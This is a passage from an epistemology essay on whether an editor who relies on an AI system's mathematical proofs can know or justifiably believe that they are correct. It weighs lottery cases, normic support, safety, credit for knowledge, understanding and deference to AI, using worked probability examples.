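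Bruce is more likely to be wrong than the owner, since the chance of a trick of the light or a sudden fault in his vision is presumably greater than one in a million. But Smith says that evidence gives a belief "normic support" if the belief would be true in the most normal situations in which someone has that evidence, where a situation is more normal if it needs less explanation. Bruce's belief has normic support and the owner's doesn't, because an error by Bruce would need an explanation, while an error by the owner would need none beyond the fact that the red value came up.

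Smith thinks a belief needs normic support to be justified. He therefore denies that the ticket holder is even justified in believing that she lost. She may believe, and can plausibly know, that her ticket very probably lost.

On this view, what the editor should believe depends on why the system fails. If every run has a 3% chance of producing a flawed proof, whatever the theorem, a flaw needs no more explanation than the result of a die roll. She can then know that the proof is very probably correct, but she shouldn't believe outright that it is. If the system fails only on proofs with long numerical estimates, and hers contains none, a flaw would require an explanation, so her belief that the proof is correct has normic support.

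A failure rate alone doesn't make the editor's case like a lottery. Smith considers an apparently healthy man who might have a fatal heart attack today. A few such people die suddenly, but each death seems to need a special explanation, while another day of good health does not. A defender of the editor could say the same of flawed proofs, since mathematicians will want to know what went wrong. But finding the faulty step only describes the flaw. To treat the flaw like the heart attack, the defender would also need to find something that interfered with how the system normally works. If the best explanation is that the system sometimes chooses badly, the editor's case is closer to the lottery.

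In *Four Arguments*, Smith gives further reasons to think the ticket holder isn't justified. He says that someone with a justified belief should be surprised to learn that it is false. But nobody should be surprised that a particular ticket won, because some ticket had to. An editor who expects about 30 flawed proofs in every 1,000 shouldn't be very surprised by one either, although a batch doesn't have to contain one.

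He also argues that a justified belief should withstand some evidence against it. In a lottery with 10,000 tickets, a stranger's remark that ticket 5472 won is enough to overturn the belief that it lost. If strangers name the winning ticket 90% of the time and otherwise name a losing ticket at random, the remark raises the probability that ticket 5472 won from 0.01% to 90%.

The editor's belief does better on this test. Suppose a specialist who catches 80% of wrong proofs but also flags 10% of correct ones says that the new proof is flawed. The probability that it is correct falls from 97% to about 80%. But part of this difference comes from the evidence rather than the belief. If a machine that flags 80% of winning tickets and 10% of losing ones flagged a single ticket, the probability of a win would rise only to about 0.08%, and the belief that the ticket lost would look very resilient.

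McGlynn, in *Justification as 'would-be' knowledge*, argues against Smith's view and defends the traditional idea that a belief is justified when the evidence makes it likely enough. Normic support also doesn't guarantee that a belief is usually true. In one of Smith's examples, roadworks delay Tim day after day, yet it can still be true, in Smith's sense, that he is normally home by six. An overseer who hadn't heard about the roadworks could have normic support for a belief that was false every evening, so she would also need to know how often her source is right.

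### Would the record count as independent support?

The editor's record is independent in one sense, because specialists compiled it without relying on the system. But Pritchard asks whether a person's whole basis for belief is safe, and the specialists' totals don't change which proof the system sent or how easily it could have sent a flawed one. Adding the totals to her reasons therefore doesn't make the editor's belief safer, just as looking up the odds doesn't make a ticket holder's belief about his ticket safer.

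Suppose that before seeing the totals, she thinks the system is equally likely to be a good one, with 3% of its proofs wrong, or a poor one, with 40% wrong. The probability that the new proof is flawed is then 21.5%. If the totals convince her that the system is good, this falls to 3%. But the probability that the system is good and this proof is one of its failures rises from 1.5% to 3%. So although the record is evidence against a flaw in general, it makes this particular explanation of one more likely.

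In *Scepticism by a Thousand Cuts*, Smith turns this pattern into a sceptical argument. If a hypothesis entails some fact, learning the fact cannot make the hypothesis less probable. So the fact that zoos are generally honest is not evidence against the hypothesis that zoos are generally honest but this one has disguised its mules. If people can know a hypothesis is false only when they have evidence against it, the visitor doesn't know that this hypothesis is false. By closure, she then doesn't know that the animal is a zebra.

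The same argument works against almost any belief with less than conclusive evidence. Smith takes the argument as a reason to re-examine its assumptions. Because it applies so widely, it can't show that the editor is worse off than the zoo visitor. She is worse off because flawed proofs actually turn up, at about three in every 100.

Pritchard's example of a careless tax adviser suggests what would help her more. The adviser's boss regularly audits his work, so a customer can rely on him to do a good job without trusting him or checking any tax returns. The audit helps because it affects the work that the customer receives. The specialists audited the system's earlier proofs, which doesn't remove any flaw in the new one. Their verdicts would help her more if she used them to decide which proofs to accept, for example by rejecting those of a type that often fails.

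So a track record can be part of the independent support that Pritchard requires, but a percentage alone isn't enough. The record has to help her avoid the cases where the system could easily go wrong, or show that there are none nearby.

### More than a score

Reliabilists would say that Pritchard asks for too much. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. By "reliable", he means that the algorithm tends to produce true outputs most of the time. Users don't have to understand how it works inside. They judge its reliability from indicators such as technical tests, the expert knowledge that went into it, and scrutiny by the scientists and others who use it.

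Durán doesn't think that high accuracy is enough to justify believing what an algorithm outputs. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a system on more than 1,850 identity photographs to label people as criminals or non-criminals from their faces, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because being a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances that a face doesn't reveal. He also warns that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, often disagreed with local doctors when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it.

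An editor who followed Durán would therefore want to know, besides the 97% figure, who had tested the system, how, and whether its methods fit this branch of mathematics. But Durán's account concerns justification, so Pritchard could agree that she is justified in believing the proof is correct and still deny that she knows it.

The lottery shows why he might. A program that prints "this ticket lost" for every ticket is right 9,999 times in a 10,000-ticket lottery, and nobody learns the result from it. In Vandenburgh's medical version, 2% of patients have a disease, so a system can reach 98% accuracy by calling everyone healthy. The editor's system can't have got its score this way, because very few long arguments are valid and no single answer would be right most of the time. It must be doing something that usually leads to valid proofs, but we can't tell from the score what that is.

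A system can also be right for the wrong reason. Vandenburgh describes a Covid detector trained on two collections of chest X-rays, one from patients with Covid and one from patients without. The collections also differed in irrelevant ways, such as the amount of space above the shoulders, and the detector used these differences. It could do well on similar images but fail in another hospital. He recommends changing an irrelevant feature to see whether the system still gets the right answer. A specialist could similarly test the system for the editor by asking it to prove the same theorem in different notation, or to prove a slightly altered, false version of the theorem.

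Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, replies most directly to the worry about hallucinations. He distinguishes harmless errors from what he calls corrosive hallucinations. An error is corrosive if it would mislead a scientist's reasoning and nobody has a method for anticipating when such errors are more likely. Scientists can manage an error if they know where to expect it.

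His first example is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of molecules. Its developers acknowledged that it could invent plausible structures in regions that have none. During training, they penalized physically impossible results, such as atoms too close together. AlphaFold 3 also scores its confidence in each part of a predicted structure, and later experiments have tended to confirm the high-scoring parts. GenCast, a weather model, produces many forecasts from different random starting points. When these diverge, forecasters know to be careful, and the spread has closely matched the size of the model's errors.

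Rathkopf thinks scientists who use such systems have better grounds for belief than a list of past successes, because well-tested theories shape the training and the confidence scores show where errors are likely. As a reliabilist, he holds that anything that filters out errors makes the remaining beliefs better justified.

A score like AlphaFold's would help the editor too. Suppose her system had marked 900 of its 1,000 proofs as high-confidence, and only three of those were wrong, with the other 27 errors among the remaining 100. By accepting the 900 and sending the rest to specialists, she would raise the share of correct proofs among those she accepts unread from 97% to 99.7%. Whether she then knows that a given high-confidence proof is correct depends on why the three were wrong. If they had a cause that she could recognize and avoid, her remaining beliefs might be safe. If not, she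 still faces the lottery problem, though with a smaller chance of error.

Rathkopf's account is about systems that represent the physical world, so he excludes models in pure mathematics. He also takes no position on whether general-purpose models can become as reliable as specialized ones.

### Must the source itself know?

If an AI system doesn't know that its proof is correct, that is another reason to doubt that the editor could learn this from the system.

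Pritchard thinks generative AI does not understand or believe its outputs, though he acknowledges that some researchers disagree. If knowledge requires belief, and the system has no beliefs, it knows nothing. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared research on language models with standard philosophical definitions of knowledge in *Defining Knowledge*, and found gaps and inconsistencies in how researchers say a model "knows" something.

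Baggio (2025) discusses this worry in terms of counter-closure principles. Under counter-closure, the reverse of the closure principle, a person who knows a conclusion only by deducing it must have known the premises. The equivalent for testimony is that a hearer can learn something from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. If this is right, an AI system without knowledge can't pass any on.

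But both principles have apparent counterexamples. Someone counts 53 guests when there are only 52, and concludes that 100 chairs will be enough. She surely knows there are enough chairs, even though her premise was false and therefore not something she knew.

The best-known counterexample for testimony is Jennifer Lackey's creationist teacher. A science teacher gives excellent lessons on evolution because that is her job, but she believes none of it and keeps this to herself. Her pupils seem to learn about evolution from her, although she doesn't know what she is teaching, since she doesn't believe it. Pritchard instead uses the example to show that people can rely on someone who doesn't deserve the kind of trust that people place in one another. He thinks the pupils can and should rely on what she tells them, but would feel betrayed if they discovered that she didn't believe it.

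The teacher's case is of limited help to the editor, because the teacher is passing on biologists' knowledge that evolution occurred. When an AI system produces a new proof, perhaps nobody yet knows that it is correct. A thermometer is a closer comparison. The editor can learn the temperature from it, even though the thermometer knows nothing and even if nobody else knew the temperature before she read it. If people can gain knowledge this way, the AI system's lack of knowledge doesn't by itself prevent her from learning that the proof is correct. But it does mean that she can't rely on the system's sincerity or sense of responsibility, and has to judge it by how well it works.

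### Knowing each and knowing them all

Even if 97% were enough for knowledge of one proof, it might not be enough for a whole set. Suppose the editor accepts 20 proofs, each 97% likely to be correct, and their errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are correct is

0.97^20 ≈ 54%.

This figure depends on the errors being independent. The chance that all 20 proofs are correct would be 97% if the same fault would ruin all of them or none, and 40% if no two could ever be wrong together. Correlated errors can therefore make a whole collection more likely to be free of errors, even though they make agreement between systems less informative.

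Suppose all 20 proofs are correct, and the editor knows this about each one. She deduces that all 20 are correct. If deduction from several known premises always gives knowledge, she now knows something that had only slightly more than a 50% chance of being true. Few people would accept this, so either she doesn't know that each proof is correct, or deduction from several known premises doesn't always give knowledge.

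The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961, makes the problem sharper. In Smith's version, a fair lottery has 10,000 tickets and one winner. If someone may believe of each ticket that it lost, and may combine her beliefs, she may believe that every ticket lost, even though she knows that one won. The editor is in nearly the same position if she accepts another 1,000 proofs. The chance that all of them are correct is less than one in ten trillion, so she can be practically certain that at least one of her 1,000 beliefs is false.

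Kyburg gave up the principle that people may always combine their justified beliefs. If we gave up a similar principle for knowledge, the editor could know that each of the 20 proofs is correct without knowing that they all are. But it would be awkward for her to go through the list saying "I know this one is correct" 20 times and then refuse to say that she knew the list contained no errors.

Smith would rather deny that the person is justified in believing of each ticket that it lost. Demanding a higher probability doesn't avoid the paradox, because someone can always imagine a larger lottery. As Smith points out, 100 tosses of a coin must produce one of 2^100 sequences, each so unlikely that the belief that it won't come up would pass any threshold anyone would want to set.

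The strict version of safety implies the same answer as Smith's. If each of 20 beliefs is true in every close possible world, then all 20 are true together in every close world. So if the editor could easily have been wrong about the set, at least one of her individual beliefs was unsafe. The more lenient version, which Pritchard has defended, allows a belief to be false in a few close worlds. Across 20 beliefs, those exceptions can add up and make the combined belief unsafe, so someone who accepts this version may have to say that the editor knows each proof is correct but not that they all are.

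Unlike probability, normic support doesn't fall just because more beliefs are combined. In Smith's account, a combined belief has as much normic support as the weakest belief in it. This makes sense if a formal checker has accepted all 20 proofs and people have confirmed the statements. Any flaw would then mean that something had gone wrong with the checking, and the editor could reasonably believe that the whole set is correct. But it also means that someone could be justified in believing that nobody in a very large group of healthy people will soon have a fatal heart attack, even though statistically at least one of them probably will. Smith acknowledges this consequence but doesn't find it clearly disastrous, and he remains neutral on whether people may always combine their justified beliefs.

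An editor who works with probabilities can decide how much risk to allow for the whole set and work backwards. To be 97% sure that all 20 proofs are correct, she needs each to be about 99.85% likely to be correct, which means an error rate of about 0.15% instead of 3%. To support that rate from a track record alone, specialists would have to check about 2,000 similar proofs and find no errors.

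## If the overseer knows, is the knowledge her own achievement?

Suppose the editor knows that the proof is correct, because the system could not easily have failed on a proof of this kind and she has good evidence of that. She has still done very little to make her belief true. The system found the argument, and the specialists did the checking that established its track record. This is a problem if knowledge must be a cognitive achievement, that is, a success (such as a true belief) due mainly to the person's own cognitive ability.

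### Success through ability

Ernest Sosa compares forming a belief to shooting an arrow. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of that skill. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa defines knowledge as apt belief, which is belief that is true because of the believer's skill.

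Greco (2004), in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*, reaches a similar view. He thinks that when people say someone knows something, they are giving her credit for getting it right. In his example, the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr. makes a leaping catch. In a second version, he trips and the ball bounces off his head into his glove. He catches the ball both times but deserves credit only for the first catch.

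On Greco's account, a person knows something if her belief comes from the dispositions she shows when she is trying to believe the truth, those dispositions make her reliable, and she is right because she is reliable. Every true belief has many causes, but Greco points out that people explain something by citing whichever cause is most important given what is normal and what they want to know. Sparks explain a fire in most buildings, but not in a welding shop, where there are always sparks. A person's ability usually counts as important because people depend on one another for information. It doesn't if something odd better explains why she is right, as with the woman who read the right time from a stopped clock.

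Chance can also displace ability as the explanation for someone's being right. For Greco, the lottery ticket holder who goes by the odds is right because of how the draw went, while the newspaper reader is right because she had the good sense to believe the paper. Chance can play this role even when the person is unaware of it. Greco imagines a visitor who has never heard of lotteries and sees customer after customer buy a slip of paper, glance at it and throw it away. He correctly predicts that the next customer will do the same, but he doesn't know it, because any good explanation of his success would have to mention the lottery. By the same reasoning, the editor can't earn credit by forgetting that her system sometimes fails at random.

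### A stranger's directions

Jennifer Lackey, who devised the example of the creationist teacher, argues that knowledge does not require this sort of credit. In her main case, Morris has just arrived at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The passerby, who has lived in the city all her life, tells him it is two blocks east, and he believes her. Lackey thinks Morris clearly knows where the tower is. But he is right because the passerby knows Chicago, and his own abilities explain very little of his success.

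One reply is that Morris doesn't know. Wayne Riggs considers it terrible practice to pick a stranger at random and believe whatever she says. Lackey answers that Morris isn't so credulous. He wouldn't have believed someone obviously drunk or someone who said the tower was in France, and he knows something about how people give directions. These modest abilities may be necessary for learning from others, but they don't explain why he is right about the two blocks.

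Greco replied that Morris must be able to tell reliable speakers from unreliable ones, and that if he can, his success is to his credit. This is the same demand for discrimination, applied to speakers instead of barns or proofs. Lackey objects that a competent liar looks much like an honest local. If knowledge required telling them apart, nobody could learn the name of the woman in the next seat on a plane, and a pupil could not learn the date of a war from a history teacher. It may matter, though, that most people who give directions are honest and roughly right, so perhaps Morris could not easily have asked a liar.

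Lackey uses the case to pose a dilemma for the credit view. In the barn façade example, good eyesight explains much of why the driver is right, yet most defenders of the view deny that the driver knows. Morris contributes far less to his own success, so no standard of credit can include him and exclude the driver.

Greco answers the barn case by saying that reliability is always relative to an environment. Ordinary eyesight is not a reliable way to identify barns in a district full of façades, but trusting strangers might still be a reliable way to get directions in Chicago. Lackey thinks this difference between the two places has nothing to do with what either person deserves credit for. Greco could reply that every ability depends on its surroundings. A good sprinter can't run fast on ice, but we still credit her with the races she wins on a track.

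### Sharing the credit

Perhaps Morris and the passerby can share the credit. Sosa gives the example of a quarterback who deserves only part of the credit for a touchdown pass, because his teammates also contributed. Sosa thinks that someone who learns from testimony likewise exercises a small part of a larger social competence, and that partial credit is enough for knowledge.

Lackey doubts that society as a whole deserves the rest of the credit. Morris might have asked a passerby who always confuses the Sears Tower with the John Hancock building, and he would then have formed a false belief in the same society. She also argues that partial credit is too easy to get for it to be enough for knowledge. Isabella spends three days on a long mathematical proof. After the first day, her roommate secretly removes a negation sign from one step, and after the second day she adds a negation sign to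 another step. The two changes happen to cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. She deserves partial credit because she could not have reached it without days of competent work, but she was too lucky to have knowledge.

Greco could say that the two jokes are so odd that they, rather than Isabella's skill, explain her true belief, and that nothing so odd happened to Morris. This gives the right answer in both cases. But then Morris knows mainly because luck played no large part in his success, and his small share of the credit adds little. Riggs's *Two problems of easy credit* distinguishes credit as praise from credit as attributability. Nobody praises an adult for tying her shoes, but the act is still attributable to her. Similarly, Morris's true belief might be attributable to him even though it is nothing to admire. It is difficult, though, to explain why his belief is attributable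 to him if Isabella's is not attributable to her.

### Knowledge and achievement apart

Pritchard concludes that knowledge and cognitive achievement can each occur without the other. Morris has knowledge, but someone else deserves most of the credit for his success. The driver among the façades has an achievement, since good eyesight leads to a true belief about a real barn. But the driver doesn't have knowledge, because the belief could easily have been false.

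Pritchard separates these cases by the kind of luck involved. With the stopped clock, luck comes between the woman's ability and her success, so the success isn't an achievement. In the façade case, ability leads to success in the normal way, and the luck is in the surroundings. Lackey replies that luck between ability and success doesn't always rule out an achievement. In one of her examples, a man sees what look like two sheep in a field. One is a goat dressed up as a sheep, but another real sheep is hidden behind a rock. His belief that there are two sheep is true partly through good eyesight and partly through luck.

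If Pritchard is right, the editor might know on the system's word that a proof is correct without having achieved anything. Conversely, a specialist might work with great skill through a correct proof from a batch that also contains flawed ones that would have fooled her. Her true belief would then be an achievement but perhaps not knowledge.

### What the editor can take credit for

Finding an error would be an achievement of the usual kind, because the overseer's own skill would explain why she was right to reject the proof. By assumption, the editor can't do this. Sosa distinguishes what explains why someone has a belief from what explains why it is correct. Reading the proof and finding no flaw may explain why the editor believes it is correct, but not why she is right.

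She can still choose her source well. Lackey accepts that a patient who researches a doctor's background before trusting her diagnosis deserves some credit for the resulting true belief. If the editor chooses her usual system over the cheaper model that is right 60% of the time, she gets, on average, 185 more correct proofs per 1,000 than if she picked one of the two at random. The specialist who catches 80% of the errors would remove only 24 wrong proofs from the better system's 1,000.

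But a good choice of system explains why most of the editor's proofs are correct without explaining why the one on her desk isn't among the 30 failures. She has a better claim to credit if she has learned which types of proof the system tends to get wrong and sends those to a specialist. When she accepts a proof of another type, her policy is part of the reason she didn't accept a flawed one. More of the success is also hers if she decides which proofs the specialists should sample, tests how many errors they miss and changes her policy in response. If they only send her their totals, she is in much the same position as Morris.

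Kallestrup and Cavasin (2025), in *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics*, use Sosa's framework to describe deferring to an authority as something a person can do well or badly. They see no real tension between thinking for oneself and deferring on matters one can't work out alone. The editor's decision to rely on the system can be judged in the same way as the archer's shot. It is accurate if the proof is correct, adroit if she decided skilfully, and apt if she is right because of that skill.

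In Sosa's framework, full competence requires skill, being in good shape and being in a suitable situation. A skilled driver, for example, also needs to be awake and on a dry road. The editor might read track records expertly and still lack full competence if she is too rushed to apply what she knows, or if the developer has changed the model since the audit.

J. Adam Carter, who worked with Pritchard on the zoo examples, is exploring the hypothesis that knowing how to do something gives a person "creditworthy control", in judgement as well as in action (University of Glasgow, *Professor J Adam Carter*). One test of the editor's control is whether she would stop accepting proofs if the system got worse. Someone who would keep following the 97% figure regardless has no such control, even while the figure is accurate.

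### Understanding as an achievement

Other people may have no reason to care whose achievement the editor's knowledge is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes Linda Zagzebski's point that a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Similarly, the journal's readers get the same valid proof however the editor came to accept it. Greco and Riggs answer that a person who is responsible for being right is in a better state than one who merely is right. They may be right, but being in that state mostly benefits the person herself.

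Pritchard thinks that what people really value is achievement, and that understanding provides it more dependably than knowledge does. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Nature and Value of Knowledge*, he holds that all understanding is by nature a cognitive achievement. He also holds that people can gain understanding, but not knowledge, by luck. In his example, Ernie comes home to find his house on fire and asks a firefighter what happened, and the firefighter correctly blames faulty wiring. Ernie doesn't realize that everyone else there in a firefighter's uniform is a loiterer in costume who would have given him a false answer. Pritchard thinks that Ernie understands why his house burned down but doesn't know that faulty wiring caused the fire, because he could so easily have asked one of the others.

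Still, understanding is harder to get from other people than knowledge is. The firefighter's answer would mean little to someone with no idea how wiring could start a fire, so Ernie has to see the connection himself. Likewise, the editor can take the system's word that a theorem follows from certain lemmas, but that alone won't give her a grasp of how it follows.

Whiting objects in *Epistemic value and achievement* that coming to understand something need not be an achievement. Some understanding comes easily, as when a good diagram makes a short argument obvious to almost anyone. Whether that counts as an achievement depends on whether achievements have to be difficult. The editor's proof is long and hard, so understanding it would be an achievement either way.

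### What is missing without understanding

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to grasp a subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* covers accounts based on manipulating a representation, knowing causes, having certain abilities and being able to explain. Someone who knows that a proof is correct without understanding it lacks several useful abilities, whichever account is right.

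The editor can't explain the result. If a reader asks why the theorem needs a particular assumption, she can only point to the page where the assumption appears. She also can't repair the proof. If someone finds a sign error, she can't tell whether it ruins the argument or takes a minute to fix. And although she may cite the theorem, she can't adapt the proof's method to a problem the theorem doesn't cover, as a mathematician who understands the proof might.

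An overseer who only has to accept or reject outputs can leave all of this to others. Engineers in charge of AI-written control software may have more need to repair it, because the machinery may have to keep running after someone finds a fault. Even they could manage without understanding the program if they could switch back to a safe older version.

How much understanding matters also depends on why people want the result. In their review of Sosa's *Epistemic Explanations* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kallestrup and Cavasin say he defends the importance of first-hand insight, a kind of understanding he associates with the humanities. On their reading, he thinks people seek such insight into questions of value but defer to authorities for practical information. They find this division too simple, and mathematics seems to support their objection. An engineer may want only to know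 that a theorem is true, while a mathematician may care mainly about why.

The editor most needs to be able to notice when conditions change, because her reason for trusting the system depends on its staying the same. Suppose the developer updates the system without telling anyone, and the error rate rises from 3% to 10%. Each month, specialists check a random 20 of the new proofs, and the editor stops accepting proofs if they find three or more errors. At a 3% error rate, she would stop by mistake in about 2% of months. At 10%, she would stop in only about 32% of months, so she would take about three months on average to react. Someone who understood the proofs might see in the first week that the system had begun to skip steps it used to justify.

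More frequent checks would shorten the delay without requiring her to learn any mathematics. She still needs some understanding of the system and its record, including what would make the old figures out of date. That is a smaller achievement than understanding the proofs, and much more realistic for her.

### Should the system's word replace her own reasons?

An overseer with some relevant skill also has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers AI systems that are reliable enough, and far enough ahead of their users in some field, to count as authorities there. One view, which he calls AI preemptionism, is that the system's output should replace the user's own reasons for and against a claim. He prefers the total evidence view, that she should weigh the output together with those reasons.

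The case for replacement rests on track records. If a source is right more often than the overseer, she will do best by adopting its answers, since giving weight to her own opinion can only lead her to depart from them. Suppose an AI system answers 97% of yes-or-no questions correctly, she answers 70% correctly on her own, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 31.2% of the questions. If she overrules the system in a random half of those cases, her accuracy falls from 97% to 83.5%.

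However, this argument only counts against weighing evidence badly. When the overseer and the system disagree, the system is still right about 93% of the time, so an overseer who weighed the evidence correctly would accept its answer with slightly less confidence. When they agree, the answer is about 98.7% likely to be correct. She would give the same answers as if she ignored her own opinion, but she would know better which ones to send to a specialist.

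Lange makes three objections to replacement. The first is that an authority may not have considered everything the user knows, while its past success and opaque workings encourage her to assume that it has. The second is that people who defer completely can get stuck with a bad authority. He thinks this is worse with AI because the systems influence what their users read and give no sign of uncertainty when they are wrong. The claim about uncertainty is too sweeping, since AlphaFold 3 reports low confidence in parts of its predictions, but it does apply to a system whose flawed proofs read as smoothly as its correct ones.

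His third objection is that users give up their own reasons and get none in return. A doctor who adopts an AI system's diagnosis may have no idea which features of the case led to it, and may stop using her own medical reasoning. The editor's case differs because the proof supplies reasons, though she can't follow them. She also has no mathematical opinion of her own, so she ends up at 97% whether she replaces her own reasons with the AI's output or weighs the two together.

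Lange proposes that overseers with more expertise defer by default but hold back in four situations: when the question is outside the field where the system has proved itself, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or when the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

A defender of replacement can accept Lange's first three exceptions, because they concern whether the source deserves trust on this occasion. She can say that the output replaces only the user's reasons about the question itself, and only while trust in the source remains justified. She can add that people often weigh evidence badly, as the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers did. This is the best reply to Lange, and it leaves only his fourth exception in dispute.

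He seems to be right about that exception. Suppose a colleague shows the editor a numerical counterexample to the theorem, and two people have checked the arithmetic. It would be absurd to ignore the counterexample just because the system is usually correct. But her evidence has to be strong. To lower the probability that the proof is correct from 97% to below 50%, the evidence must be more than 32 times as likely to turn up if the proof is flawed as if it is correct. A checked counterexample easily meets that standard, unlike a feeling that the proof reads oddly.

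Lange also hopes that weighing their own reasons will keep experts from losing their skills, but this may not be enough by itself. If the system is so good that an expert's opinion almost never changes the decision, she has little incentive to form one carefully. She would get better practice from marking a random sample of proofs in full. This also matters to the editor, because her trust in the system depends on some specialists still being able to find its mistakes.
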